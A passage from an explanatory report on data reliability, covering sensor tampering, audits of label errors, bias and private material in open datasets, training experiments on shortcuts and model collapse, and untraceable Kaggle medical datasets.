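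It is unclear how often criminals succeed with such tools. Much of the published data comes from companies that sell protection against them. The World Economic Forum sells no such protection, but its *Unmasking Cybercrime* (2026) assesses the quality of 17 face-swapping tools and related techniques, not how often they are used. Many of the tools were imperfect, but some could impersonate a person convincingly in real time. There is clearly a market for such tools, as Biometric Update's *KYC bypass tools sold on Telegram to defeat biometric checks* describes channels that offer virtual cameras and stolen biometric data to people who want to launder money. However, the researchers who examined the Android toolkit found no evidence that criminals were using it widely.

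### Cotton in an air monitor

Sometimes the people responsible for a sensor have the strongest reason to falsify its readings. In February and March 2016, environmental officials in the Chang'an district of Xi'an, China, repeatedly blocked the air inlet of a national monitoring station with cotton yarn. The yarn trapped dust before it could reach the instrument, so the station measured cleaner air than the air outside.

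China's Supreme People's Court later published the case as a guide for other judges. In its account, one official had kept a key to the station and memorised its computer password while helping to move the equipment. His superior knew about the cotton yarn and did not stop him, asking only that he bring the pollution figures down. The officials also had the station's surveillance video deleted. The station sent its readings to the national monitoring centre every hour, and the environment ministry used them to rank 74 cities by air quality. In 2017 a court convicted five people of damaging a computer information system, an offence much like the one in Météo-France's complaint.

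### Why incidents go uncounted

People often mistake tampering for an ordinary fault. According to a man named Brana, quoted in Oddity Central's *Gamblers Allegedly Tamper with Weather Station Sensors to Win Polymarket Bets*, weather observers suspected sensor drift and then a maintenance problem after the first spike in Paris. They began to investigate only after the second spike. If a gambler had stopped after one win, the record might have shown only a faulty reading.

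Successful deception can also look like normal activity. When a bank accepts a prepared video, it records a new customer, and a voice assistant that obeys an ultrasonic command may log it as a request from its owner. In Xi'an, the people who altered the readings could also destroy the evidence.

Researchers have demonstrated attacks on microphones, cameras and laser scanners, but no court case, official notice or news report appears to document a crime committed with inaudible commands, a laser aimed at a microphone or scanner, or radio interference in a camera cable. Such crimes may have gone unnoticed, but if they were common, some would probably have come to light.

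Motive and ease explain the known cases better than technical novelty does. The suspected tampering in Paris could earn thousands of dollars for a few minutes' work at an unguarded instrument, and the officials in Xi'an had a key and wanted to improve a ranking. Satellite-navigation spoofing takes more skill, but armed forces have the equipment and a pressing reason to use it. Ease is not enough without a motive. An ordinary loudspeaker can play an inaudible command, but making a stranger's phone open a web page seldom earns much money.

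The record probably exaggerates this pattern, because crude tampering is easier to discover. Anyone looking at a graph could see the temperature in Paris jump by five degrees, but changes as small as those in the GenCast simulation would probably pass for ordinary measurement error.

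## Audits of open datasets

The records in an open dataset stay available, so researchers can check them years later, whereas they cannot retake a suspicious sensor reading from the past. Some of the most heavily used datasets contained faults that hundreds of earlier users had missed or ignored.

### Wrong labels

Developers usually judge a model on a test set, a group of labelled examples kept out of training, and assume the labels are right. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) checked ten popular test sets of images, text and sound. Checking every label by hand would have cost too much, so they first used a program to pick out the suspicious ones.

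The program uses a model that predicts each example's label without having trained on that example. It estimates how many labels are wrong by comparing the predictions with the existing labels. It then ranks the examples by the probability the model assigns to the most likely other label, minus the probability it assigns to the existing one. If a picture is labelled "tiger" and the model assigns 5% to tiger and 90% to cheetah, the score is 0.85. Five paid online workers checked each of the highest-scoring examples, and a label counted as wrong if fewer than three of them accepted it. For the largest datasets, the workers checked only a sample.

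| Test set | Flagged | Checked | Confirmed wrong | Estimated share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 100 | 100 | 15 | 0.15% |
| AudioSet (sounds) | 307 | 307 | 275 | 1.35% |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 1,310 | 1,310 | 725 | 2.90% |
| ImageNet (photographs) | 5,440 | 5,440 | 2,916 | 5.83% |
| QuickDraw (sketches) | 6,825,383 | 2,500 | 1,870 | 10.12% |

The average label error rate across the ten datasets was 3.3%, which is a minimum because workers checked only the labels the program had flagged. For ImageNet, Northcutt and colleagues also had experts check some of the unflagged images, spending about a minute on each instead of the workers' five seconds. The experts found label errors in 16% of the unflagged images they checked, which raises the estimated error rate for ImageNet from 6% to nearly 20%.

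That higher figure uses a broad definition of an error, which includes pictures that show two things, where the given label is correct but another would be too. If the experts' proportions hold for the whole set, such pictures make up about half of the errors. The labels that are simply wrong come to roughly 9%.

Correcting the labels hardly changed the ranking of 34 models on ImageNet as a whole, but nearly reversed it on the mislabelled images alone. On those images, the model that ranked first under the original labels ranked 29th under the corrected ones, and the model that had ranked last came first. Larger models had probably learned the annotators' habitual mistakes. Northcutt and colleagues calculated that if mislabelled images made up about 9% of the test instead of 3%, ResNet-18 would outperform the larger ResNet-50.

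*Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (Larson and Leach, 2026) reviewed all 400,000 scanned pages in RVL-CDIP, the standard test for software that sorts documents into types such as letters, invoices and résumés. The pages come from lawsuits against American tobacco companies. About 10.5% had the wrong label, with rates from 1.5% for résumés to 31.3% for letters. The dataset's makers had never published definitions of the 16 types, so Larson and Leach wrote their own. Some pages they counted as mislabelled may have been correct by the original labellers' standards.

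The best reported score on this test is 98.8%, which a model that sorts pages correctly should not be able to reach. If the test pages have the same 10.5% error rate as the rest, a model that matches 98.8% of the labels must reproduce at least 9.3 of those 10.5 percentage points, or nearly nine in ten of the wrong labels. This may be partly because 35.2% of the test pages have a duplicate or near-duplicate among the training pages, so a model can memorize their labels, whether right or wrong.

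Models can also use a shortcut to classify the pages, because most carry identification codes stamped on them for the lawsuits. A program given only features of those codes picked the right type 69% of the time, compared with about 6% for guessing. A leading model's score fell 11 points when Larson and Leach removed the codes. They have released a corrected version of the dataset. The 13 models they retrained with all the faults repaired scored 0.9 to 2.9 points higher than before, apparently because the wrong labels had lowered scores more than the duplicates and codes had raised them.

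Some labels cannot be corrected because there is no right answer. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) re-examined labels in four collections used to train and test object detectors, and recorded the spread of answers for each object instead of a single label. For one vehicle in KITTI, a collection of street scenes, 69% of the answers were "van", 8% were "truck" and most of the rest were "can't solve".

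### Missing people

A dataset with perfect labels can still underrepresent some groups. The best-known audit of this kind is *Gender Shades*, which Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published in 2018. They classified the faces in two public benchmarks by skin type and found that about 80% of the people in one and 86% in the other had lighter skin. They then assembled 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries and used them to test three commercial gender-classification programs. None of the programs misclassified more than 0.8% of lighter-skinned men, but one misclassified 34.7% of darker-skinned women. A test set with few darker-skinned women would have hidden this gap, as the earlier arithmetic of skewed samples showed.

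All three companies soon lowered their error rates. When Buolamwini and Deborah Raji repeated the test, IBM's error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen from 34.7% to about 17%, and Microsoft's from 20.8% to 1.5%.

Buolamwini and Gebru could not inspect the companies' training data, so they did not prove that skewed data caused the errors. Better evidence came from NIST, which tested 189 face-recognition algorithms in 2019. False matches, in which an algorithm mistakes two people for the same person, were often 10 to 100 times more common in some groups than in others. Many algorithms did badly on East Asian faces, but several developed in China did not, as one would expect if the training data mattered. These figures are for products that their makers have since replaced.

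Filtering a text dataset can disproportionately remove text by or about particular groups. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) examined C4, a filtered collection of 365 million web documents. One filter deleted every document containing a word on a banned list, which disproportionately removed text in African American English and text about LGBTQ people. The makers of FineWeb, a newer collection, disclose skews in *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024): "man" is more common than other gender terms, and "christian" is more common than other religious terms. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) reports that sites that block AI crawlers are unevenly spread across the web, so a later crawl may be skewed differently from an earlier one even if the filters stay the same.

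### Illegal and private material

LAION-5B shows how little the makers of a very large dataset may know about its contents. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (2026) recounts how LAION, a non-profit founded by a German schoolteacher, took image links and their descriptions from Common Crawl's archive to make a list of 5.86 billion pairs. Developers trained Stable Diffusion, Midjourney and Google's Imagen on parts of that list.

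In December 2023 David Thiel of Stanford University reported that some of the links in LAION's dataset led to images of child sexual abuse. He used the safety scores supplied with the dataset to select likely links, then had them compared with digital fingerprints of known abuse images, a method that misses images the authorities have never catalogued. *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that hundreds were found. LAION withdrew the dataset in December 2023 and released a version without the detected links in August 2024. The new version does not affect copies that people had already downloaded or models already trained on them.

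Private material is far more common. In *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025) audited CommonPool, a successor to LAION-5B with 12.8 billion image-text pairs. They downloaded a random 0.1% of it, searched the captions and the text inside the images for words and numbers that might indicate private information, and checked the matches by eye. They found images of credit cards, passports, driving licences and children's birth certificates.

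The auditors counted résumés cautiously. A keyword search returned 3,770 samples, of which 3,634 could still be downloaded. Only 805 were legible résumés or cover letters that appeared genuine. For 168 of those, the auditors found an online profile or news report that matched in at least three details, such as a job title or graduation year. Multiplying the 168 by a thousand, with a margin for sampling error, gives an estimate of 136,000 to 200,000 in the whole collection. This estimate leaves out anyone without a public profile.

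To protect people, CommonPool's download program blurs every face that a detector has found, unless the user switches the blurring off. Hong and colleagues estimate that the detector missed faces in at least 100 million images.

Such lists of links also become harder to audit as the links fail. All of CommonPool's links worked when its makers compiled it in March 2023, but 21.4% failed in April 2025. Some of the images behind the failed links still open in a browser, probably because the websites block only automatic downloads. But about 35% of the failures were broken or dead links, and an auditor may be unable to see those images even if earlier users still have copies.

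### Copies without origins

Records often lose their documentation when they are copied from one dataset to another. In 2023, the Data Provenance Initiative, a group of researchers who trace where training data comes from, audited more than 1,800 text datasets. They compared the licences shown on hosting sites with the licences the original creators had chosen. The sites listed no licence for more than 70% of the datasets, and more than half of the licences they did list were wrong. A developer who relied on the site could unknowingly break the creator's terms.

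*Copycats* (Jiménez-Sánchez, Avlona and colleagues, 2024) traces copies of medical image datasets on Kaggle and Hugging Face, where anyone can upload a dataset. Its main example is the ISIC archive of skin photographs, which researchers use to train models to recognise melanoma. The original datasets take up 38 gigabytes. In May 2024 Kaggle held 640 ISIC-related datasets totalling 2.35 terabytes, about 60 times as much. Some uploaders had cropped the images or added annotations, but several versions with around 13,000 downloads gave no source or licence. One person had uploaded another medical dataset "as a backup". Contents also sometimes changed. For example, a dataset called "ACDC lung" contained pictures of hearts.

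The information uploaders leave out can matter more than the licence. Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues explain that machine-learning users often want only images and diagnoses, so uploaders drop the patient numbers. If a patient has five photographs of the same mole, a developer without patient numbers may put four in the training set and one in the test set, and the model can then classify the fifth correctly by recognising the mole. Scanner and hospital details are just as easy to lose, and without them nobody can check whether a model is using the scanner or hospital as a shortcut to the diagnosis.

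The original datasets are often poorly documented too. *VIDS* (2026) gave four well-known medical image datasets an average provenance score of 0.4 out of 5, though against a standard the paper itself proposes. *Medical Imaging AI Competitions Lack Fairness* (2025) found no information on the scanner in 43% of competition tasks and no criteria for selecting cases in 49%.

The largest count of duplicates so far covers 564,885 three-dimensional scans from 1,034 public datasets. In *Dataset Collections*, Kirchhoff, Roy and colleagues (2026) shrank each scan to a grid of 16 × 16 × 16 cells and recorded whether each cell was brighter or darker than the scan's median, which gave a string of 4,096 ones and zeros. They counted two scans as duplicates if their strings differed in at most 100 places. They used this method because checksums miss any copy that has been altered even slightly.

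This method, combined with manual tracing and adjustments for particular datasets, found 118,487 duplicate pairs. Removing the surplus copies would shrink the collection by only 7.2%, but the copies connect datasets that look independent. More than half of the datasets shared scans with another (counting OpenNeuro's many small datasets as one), and 107 of them formed one connected cluster. For example, FLARE23 and DAP-Atlas both include scans from a third dataset, AutoPET, so a developer who trains on one and tests on the other is partly testing on the training data.

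The true number of duplicates is certainly higher than the method's count. Kirchhoff and colleagues checked 5,000 pairs by eye, each a scan and its closest match. They found real duplicates in 989 of the 1,000 pairs the method had flagged and in 974 of the 4,000 it had not. The method can miss rotated or cropped copies altogether.

### Why popularity hides faults

A researcher who wants to compare a new model with older ones has to use the dataset that the older papers used, and the new paper gives the next researcher another reason to choose it. A dataset may be reused only because it is easy to get and convenient for comparison, even though each reuse looks like an endorsement. Larson and Leach surveyed 34 papers and found that 23 tested document sorting only on RVL-CDIP. The makers of RVL-CDIP had warned in 2015 that its source archive had "missing or erroneous tags". The stroke, diabetes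 and autism tables behind many medical prediction models spread in much the same way.

Hosting sites can make a flawed dataset look reliable. Kaggle gives each dataset a usability score and uses it to rank search results. Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues found faults even in datasets with a perfect score. This can happen because an uploader can earn points by stating that the data will "never" be updated or by giving the origin as "uses internet sources".

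Popular datasets tend to have better documentation. In *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI*, Yang (2024) analysed 7,433 description pages on Hugging Face. Every suggested section was filled in for 86% of the 100 most downloaded datasets, compared with 7.9% of those with no downloads. But popularity is a much poorer guide to whether the records are right than to whether a description exists, because a person can fill in every section without opening the data.

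After an audit, the corrections have to reach people who already have the old file. Jiménez-Sánchez (2025) presents an online review that links medical image datasets to later research on them, which would help developers who check it.

### Machine-written pages

The 2021 audit of C4 found a significant amount of machine-generated text, such as automatic translations, and predicted that the proportion would grow. Two studies from 2026 measured that proportion in Common Crawl's archive.

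*How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, by Bestvater, Smith and colleagues at the Pew Research Center (2026), ran the Open Pangram detector on 10,000 English pages collected in July 2026. It found significant signs of AI writing in 10% of them. The share was about the same on .com sites but only about 1% on .edu and .gov sites. Among pages published since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, it was over a third. That last figure is less certain because only 10% to 15% of pages carry a publication date and, as Pew notes, those pages are not a random selection.

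Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, arrived at about 24% for August 2026. They sampled 5.1 million pages in all languages from 71 crawls since 2019 and corrected for the detectors' mistakes. The principle of the correction is simple. If p is the true share of AI pages, s the share of those that a detector catches and f the share of human pages it wrongly flags, then the share it reports is

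q = p·s + (1 − p)·f

and therefore p = (q − f)/(s − f). A detector that reports 10%, catches 60% of AI pages and wrongly flags 1% of human ones implies a true share of about 15%. Visokay and colleagues estimated f partly from pages older than modern chatbots, and s from texts of known origin.

Both teams used Open Pangram, but Visokay and colleagues also ran a second detector on the English pages, left out pages with less than 500 characters of main text, and chose, weighted and corrected their sample differently. Any of this could contribute to the difference between 10% and 24%. Language does not explain it, since Visokay and colleagues found more AI text in English than in other languages. Until someone applies both methods to the same pages, a reasonable summary is that the share of AI text is between a tenth and a quarter. The direction is clearer. Visokay and colleagues estimate that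 the share has been rising by about eight percentage points a year since January 2025. It was lowest on the most linked-to sites, at 11.6%, and highest on the least linked-to, at 27.5%.

These figures are shares of a crawl, and a developer's filters may raise or lower them before training begins. They also don't measure accuracy, since an AI-written page may be correct and the historian's wrong date came entirely from people. There seems to be no comparable measurement of AI-made images in open collections. CommonPool's links date from 2014 to 2022, before most such images were made, but a collection built from today's web would not exclude them by date.

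### Is some noise worth the scale?

Many practitioners accept some bad data in order to have enough data. Northcutt and colleagues cite earlier research concluding that neural networks tolerate wrong labels well, and the theory of random mislabelling also suggests this. Nobody could check 12.8 billion pictures by hand, and a model trained only on the few that were checked might well be worse.

Most audits cannot settle this, because they count faults without training a model on repaired data, as Larson and Leach did. Audits also don't show how bad an ordinary dataset is, because auditors tend to examine datasets, or parts of datasets, that they already suspect. *MMLongBench-Doc-V2* (2026), which corrects a test of how well models read long documents, looked mainly at questions that one system had answered confidently and scored zero on. It states that the error rate of the whole test "remains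 unmeasured". Together, the published audits therefore probably exaggerate how common faults are, even though several undercount the faults in the dataset they examined.

The argument from scale is weakest for test sets, which are small enough to check. Mistakes in training data may partly cancel out, but a wrong answer in a test set lowers the score of every model that gets the question right. Successive versions of one leading document model differ by as little as 0.19 percentage points on RVL-CDIP, where more than 10% of the labels are wrong.

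The case for keeping private material in open datasets is fairly weak. CommonPool's makers found that models trained with blurred faces performed about as well as models trained without blurring. When Larson and Leach replaced the personal details in 445 résumés with invented ones, their document classifier classified each résumé the same way as before.

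## Training experiments with skewed, mislabelled and machine-generated data

In the experiments below, researchers compared models trained on versions of a dataset that differed in one respect, such as the share of women or the share of wrong labels. Many of the experiments used chest X-rays, because hospitals have released hundreds of thousands with diagnoses attached.

The usual measure is the AUC ("area under the curve"). A model scores each X-ray on how likely it is to show a disease. The AUC is the probability that a random patient with the disease gets a higher score than a random patient without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model has 1.

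### Training sets with too few women

Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues (2020), in *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis*, drew training sets from 112,120 chest X-rays released by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). They raised the share of women from 0% to 100% in steps of 25 percentage points while keeping the number of images the same. Men and women had equal numbers of cases of each of 14 diseases. They repeated the experiment with 20 random selections and tested each model on men and women separately.

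Models trained only on men did worse on women than models trained only on women, and the reverse was also true. Even when women made up 25% of the training set, average performance on them was significantly lower than with an even split. Models trained on an even split did as well on each sex as models trained only on that sex. The pattern was the same with two other types of neural network and with a second collection, CheXpert. The article shows the size of the losses only in charts. Its text reports their statistical significance, which does not establish whether they are large enough to matter to patients.

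Some patients in the NIH collection had as many as 184 X-rays, so a few people could strongly influence a model. Weng, Bigdeli and colleagues (2023), in *Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias*, repeated the experiment with one X-ray per patient and training sets of 0%, 50% and 100% women. The share of women still mattered, but it did not explain the whole performance gap between the sexes. For collapsed lungs, models tested on NIH images did better on men even after training only on women, while on CheXpert they did better on women. Cropping out the breasts, which can obscure the lungs, did not close the gap. Models trained on either collection showed a large gap only when tested on NIH images, so part of the cause probably lies in those images or their labels.

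*When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* (Alloula, Jones and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation for why a group's share of the training data matters in some cases and not in others. In one experiment, a model had to tell even handwritten digits from odd ones. Removing all the red digits from the final round of training did almost no harm, because colour has nothing to do with the answer, but removing the digits on one side of five sharply reduced accuracy on those digits. In general, a group's share mattered more when the model represented that group very differently from the rest.

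The same team tested two radiology models that had already trained on more than a million images. Balancing the final training data by sex or race had little effect, while balancing it by the angle of the X-ray or the type of procedure raised accuracy by two or three percentage points. This is compatible with the 2020 result because Larrazabal and colleagues' networks had trained only on ordinary photographs before the experiment, so they had to learn what women's chest X-rays look like from the experiment's own data.

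Recent models can look fair or unfair depending on the measure. *CLARiTy* (2025) reports a difference of 0.001 to 0.003 in AUC between men and women on the NIH test set. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* tested another model on a Spanish collection and found that the rate of missed diagnoses differed between the sexes by more than five percentage points for 31 of 48 findings, and by 24.1 points for one. The two measures can disagree even for a single model. If a model ranks women correctly among themselves but gives them all lower scores than men, using one cut-off for both sexes misses more women.

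### Adding records and changing weights

Collecting more records from a neglected group, the obvious remedy, does not always work. *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness* (2026) found that increasing a racial group's share of intensive-care data did not reliably improve results for that group. Selecting the extra records carefully and then recalibrating the model's scores worked best for most groups.

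Developers who cannot collect more records can give the existing ones different weights. In a common method, a person from group s with outcome c gets the weight

w = P(s)·P(c) / P(s, c)

where P(s) is the group's share of the data, P(c) is the outcome's share, and P(s, c) is the share of people with both. The weights remove any association between group and outcome.

Reweighting can do harm if the association between group and disease is real. Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Reweighting is not Harmless*, simulated a minority that made up 20% of patients and had a disease rate of 13.5%, compared with 10% for everyone else. The overall rate is 10.7%, so each ill member of the minority gets a weight of 10.7/13.5, or about 0.79, and the model learns to underestimate the group's risk. After reweighting, it missed about 82 more cases per 10,000 members of the minority. The gap between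 the two groups' rates of missed cases narrowed, but about three-quarters of the narrowing came from missing more cases in the minority. Overall accuracy hardly changed, so a developer who looked only at that figure would not have noticed the harm.

The formula would not have changed Larrazabal and colleagues' training sets, because men and women had equal disease rates in them and every weight would have been 1. A developer could weight by group size instead, but giving the same few women more weight adds no new examples of women's X-rays.

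### When the source gives away the diagnosis

Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, many researchers trained models on X-rays of Covid patients from one source and X-rays of other patients from another. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) recreated such a dataset. Its Covid X-rays all came from a collection of 408 images taken from scientific articles and websites, and its X-rays of other patients came from the NIH collection.

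The two sources differed in ways unrelated to the lungs. Radiographers mark the left or right side of an X-ray with a small letter, and its style varied between the sources. Some images from articles had arrows on them, and the patients' shoulders tended to be nearer the top of the picture. Since every Covid case came from one source, any feature that identified the source also predicted the diagnosis. Training favours features that separate the labels, and a printed letter is easier to recognise than a faint shadow in the lung. The test set came from the same merged collection, so a model that recognised the source could get nearly every answer right.

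DeGrave and colleagues also built a second dataset with images only from one region of Spain. Even there, 58% of the images in the Covid collection were taken from the front of the patient, compared with 5% of the others. The team trained a model on each dataset. Both models had AUCs above 0.99 on new images from their own dataset, but only 0.70 and 0.76 on images from the other. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, so the models lost roughly half of their advantage over guessing.

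To check the cause, the researchers copied the letter from a Covid patient's X-ray onto the X-ray of a patient without Covid. The model's estimated chance of Covid rose from about one in a million to about 50%. Swapping random patches of the same size had much less effect. Simpler models had the same problem, and so did models tested only on Covid cases in which a radiologist had seen signs of the disease.

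An earlier experiment shows how the problem grows with the difference between sources. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) took 10,000 patients from each of two American hospital systems and kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5%. In one version of the dataset, both systems had that rate. In another, the rates were 9.9% and 0.1%. Ranking patients by hospital alone would give an AUC of about 0.76 on the second version, which is higher than the trained pneumonia model achieved on the first. A network trained to identify the hospital was right for more than 99.9% of X-rays from these two systems.

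Better data collection can prevent the shortcut. In *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023) compared two Covid datasets of similar size. One was COVIDx, a public collection. The other came from a single American health system, Henry Ford, which collected positive and negative cases in the same hospitals over the same months.

| Training data | AUC on new images from the same sources | AUC at other hospitals |
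|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia, equal rates at both systems | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| Pneumonia, rates of 9.9% and 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| Covid, COVIDx | 1.00 | 0.57–0.61 |
| Covid, Henry Ford | 0.78 | 0.75–0.79 |

In both comparisons, the model that scored lower on its own sources performed better on others, so a developer relying on the usual test would have picked the wrong model.

Zhang, Griner and colleagues also found a way to look for shortcuts before training a diagnostic model, though it finds only those that researchers think to test for. They took X-rays of healthy people, changed the contrast or sharpness of half the images, and trained programs to recognise the change. These programs had learned nothing about disease, yet they separated the Covid cases in COVIDx from the others with AUCs of 0.81 and 0.84. On three datasets that medical professionals had compiled, they did little better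 than guessing.

More images from the same merged sources would not have helped, because they would have had the same letters and arrows. Reweighting can help if the data includes some exceptions. In Waterbirds, a standard test of shortcuts, most pictures of waterbirds have water in the background, but some have land. *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (2026) gave more weight to pictures that its method identified as exceptions, and accuracy on the worst-affected group rose from 57.3% to 80.8% in a single run on that one dataset. The merged Covid datasets had no exceptions, and Janizek told the University of Washington's news site that the usual techniques fail when source and disease match perfectly.

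Testing a model at another hospital exposes many shortcuts but not all. If Covid patients were more often men at both hospitals, a model could improve its score at both by recognising men. DeGrave and colleagues found that models could still identify a patient's sex at new hospitals, so even an AUC of 0.76 may overstate how much a model had learned about the disease.

### Random and systematic label errors

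Neural networks can learn from data in which most labels are wrong, provided the errors are random. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (2017), Rolnick, Veit and colleagues added 100 randomly labelled examples for every correctly labelled one in MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. The model still classified more than 90% of the test digits correctly.

This works because the right label is still the most common one, as it was with the randomly mislabelled mushrooms. Among 101 labels for pictures of a seven, one is right by design and about ten of the random ones are right by chance, so the right label appears about eleven times and each of the nine wrong digits about ten. Because this lead is so narrow, the model needs many examples to find the right answer, and Rolnick and colleagues found that the dataset had to grow as the share of wrong labels rose. Priebe, Huang and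 colleagues proved in *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* (2022) that, with enough data, certain networks can tolerate any rate of evenly spread errors below (K − 1)/K, where K is the number of possible labels. For ten digits the limit is 90%, and about 89% of the labels in the example are wrong.

Systematic errors do not cancel out in this way. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers marked 25% of the diseased patients in one group as healthy. They trained ten models on these labels and ten on the original ones, then tested them all on correct labels. When a network could not easily use the images to tell the two groups apart (an AUC below 0.9), the false labels caused no statistically significant loss of accuracy. As the groups became easier to distinguish, accuracy fell further for the mislabelled group,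 while the other group was mostly unaffected.

In borderline cases, mislabelling one group of patients can do more harm if the model can tell that group apart from others. Suppose that two groups have equal numbers of patients with a certain kind of X-ray, and that 60% of these patients in each group have the disease. If a quarter of the disease cases in one group are labelled "healthy", only 45% of that group's X-rays carry the disease label. A model that recognises the group and predicts the more common label will call them all healthy. If the model can't tell the groups apart, it learns from both together. The disease label then appears on 52.5% of the X-rays, so the model still predicts disease, the more likely diagnosis.

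One-sided errors can do more damage than this at a far lower rate. In the vehicle experiment described earlier, relabelling 0.5% of the examples made a model misclassify nearly all trucks.

Real medical labels contain systematic errors too. According to Weng and colleagues, software that extracted diagnoses from radiologists' reports tended to label "no change from previous" as "no finding", which would mislabel patients whose disease was stable. Test results improved consistently when the researchers chose an X-ray with a disease label for each patient who had one, instead of choosing at random. They took this as evidence that many "no finding" labels were wrong.

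Adding data with the same errors only reinforces them in the model, and a test set with the same errors hides the problem. Reweighting may help or harm. Ionescu and colleagues point out that if doctors fail to record a minority's cases, the group appears healthier than it is, and the weights may partly correct this. But their simulated minority has a true disease rate of 13.5%. If a quarter of its cases went unrecorded, its apparent rate would be 10.1%, almost the same as everyone else's, and the weights would change almost nothing. A developer cannot tell from the recorded data alone which situation applies, so someone has to re-examine a sample of patients to find out.

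### Models trained on the output of models

As AI systems produce more of the web's content, new models increasingly learn from the output of older ones. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, warned that this could cause "model collapse", in which each generation loses part of what the previous one had learned, starting with rare cases.

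A simple simulation shows the mechanism. A bag holds 100 slips of paper, each with a different word. Someone draws a slip at random, writes down the word and puts the slip back. After 100 draws, the written list becomes the contents of the next bag. Each word has a 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%, chance of never being drawn, so on average only 63 different words reach the second bag. A word that has disappeared cannot come back. About 27 words remain after five rounds and 16 after ten, and eventually every slip has the same word. The words are always copied correctly, so the loss comes only from the limited number of draws. Common words last longer than rare ones, so a test made up mostly of common words would barely detect the early losses.

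Shumailov and colleagues trained a small language model, OPT-125m, on Wikipedia articles. They used it to generate a dataset of the same size, trained the next model on that, and repeated the process. Later models still learned part of the task, but they made more errors and sometimes produced text that the first model would never have written. When they kept a random 10% of the original articles in each round, performance fell only slightly.

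Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, objected that people do not delete the old web when they publish new pages. They trained series of small language models on children's stories. Errors grew with every round when each model's output replaced the previous data, but stayed level or fell when they added the output to all the earlier data. Dataset size alone did not explain the difference, because models trained on growing amounts of purely machine-written text still got worse, though more slowly.

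In the bag simulation, this means keeping the original 100 slips and adding each new list to them, so no word can disappear. Gerstgrasser and colleagues also proved that, in a simple model that fits a straight-line relationship, each round adds the same amount of error if new data replaces old. Ten rounds then add ten times as much error as one. If data accumulates instead, the batch added in round i is only 1/i of the total and adds about 1/i² as much squared error as the first batch. The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds 1.65, however many rounds there are.

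Keeping the old data did not prevent all damage. In an experiment with pictures of faces, errors still rose slowly, and details such as glasses disappeared. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) notes that a model trained on accumulated data can end up worse than one trained only on real data. In the language experiment, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the "real" stories, so it tested whether keeping the original data helps, not whether human writing has special value.

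In 2026 the two sides still describe the danger differently. In August, *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* repeated the view that collapse is "highly sensitive to even minimal synthetic fractions" of the data. The two sides disagree partly because they define collapse differently. Gerstgrasser and colleagues say a model has avoided collapse if its errors stop growing, even if they settle at a higher level than before, whereas Shumailov and colleagues count the loss of rare material as an early stage of collapse. Both teams' experiments support keeping the original data. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) treats the amount of data needed to prevent collapse as an open question.

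The web resembles the experiment that accumulated data more than the one that replaced it, since archives such as Common Crawl's keep pages from before chatbots. But a developer who trains on a fixed number of pages, chosen at random from a growing archive, will use fewer of the old ones each year. Developers also filter what they collect, which neither team did in its main experiments. Complete collapse therefore seems unlikely, but a gradual loss of rare facts and styles is harder to rule out.

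Machine-generated records can also bring back the shortcut problem. *Improving Performance, Robustness, and Fairness of Radiographic AI Models* describes a 2025 experiment that combined 565,000 synthetic chest X-rays with 66,000 real ones. Synthetic images can look convincing to a person and still differ consistently from real ones. A contrast detector from Zhang, Griner and colleagues distinguished real X-rays from one image generator's output almost perfectly. If a developer used that generator to supply extra cases of a rare disease, a model could learn to recognise the generator's images instead of the disease.

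## Medical prediction models built on fake or untraceable datasets

The researchers in those training experiments usually knew what was wrong with their data, often because they had introduced the fault themselves. A developer who downloads a medical dataset may not even know whether the patients existed. Many developers use such data to build clinical prediction models, which estimate a person's chance of having or developing a disease. A doctor might use the estimate to decide whether to order a scan or prescribe a drug.

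### The stroke and diabetes tables

Alexander Gibson, a doctoral student at the Queensland University of Technology (QUT), was searching Kaggle for data for his thesis when he noticed that many of its medical datasets had no information about where they came from. In *Evidence of unreliable data and poor data provenance*, Gibson, White and colleagues (2026) examined two popular ones, on stroke and on diabetes. The stroke table has 5,110 rows, each supposedly a patient, and 12 columns, including age, type of work, blood glucose, body mass index (BMI) and whether the patient had a stroke.

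The team checked the two datasets against nine provenance items from TRIPOD+AI, a checklist for reporting prediction models. Neither dataset's description included when, where, why or how the data were collected, and QUT (2026) reports a score of 0 out of 9. Even so, Gibson and colleagues found 125 peer-reviewed studies that had built prediction models from one or both datasets.

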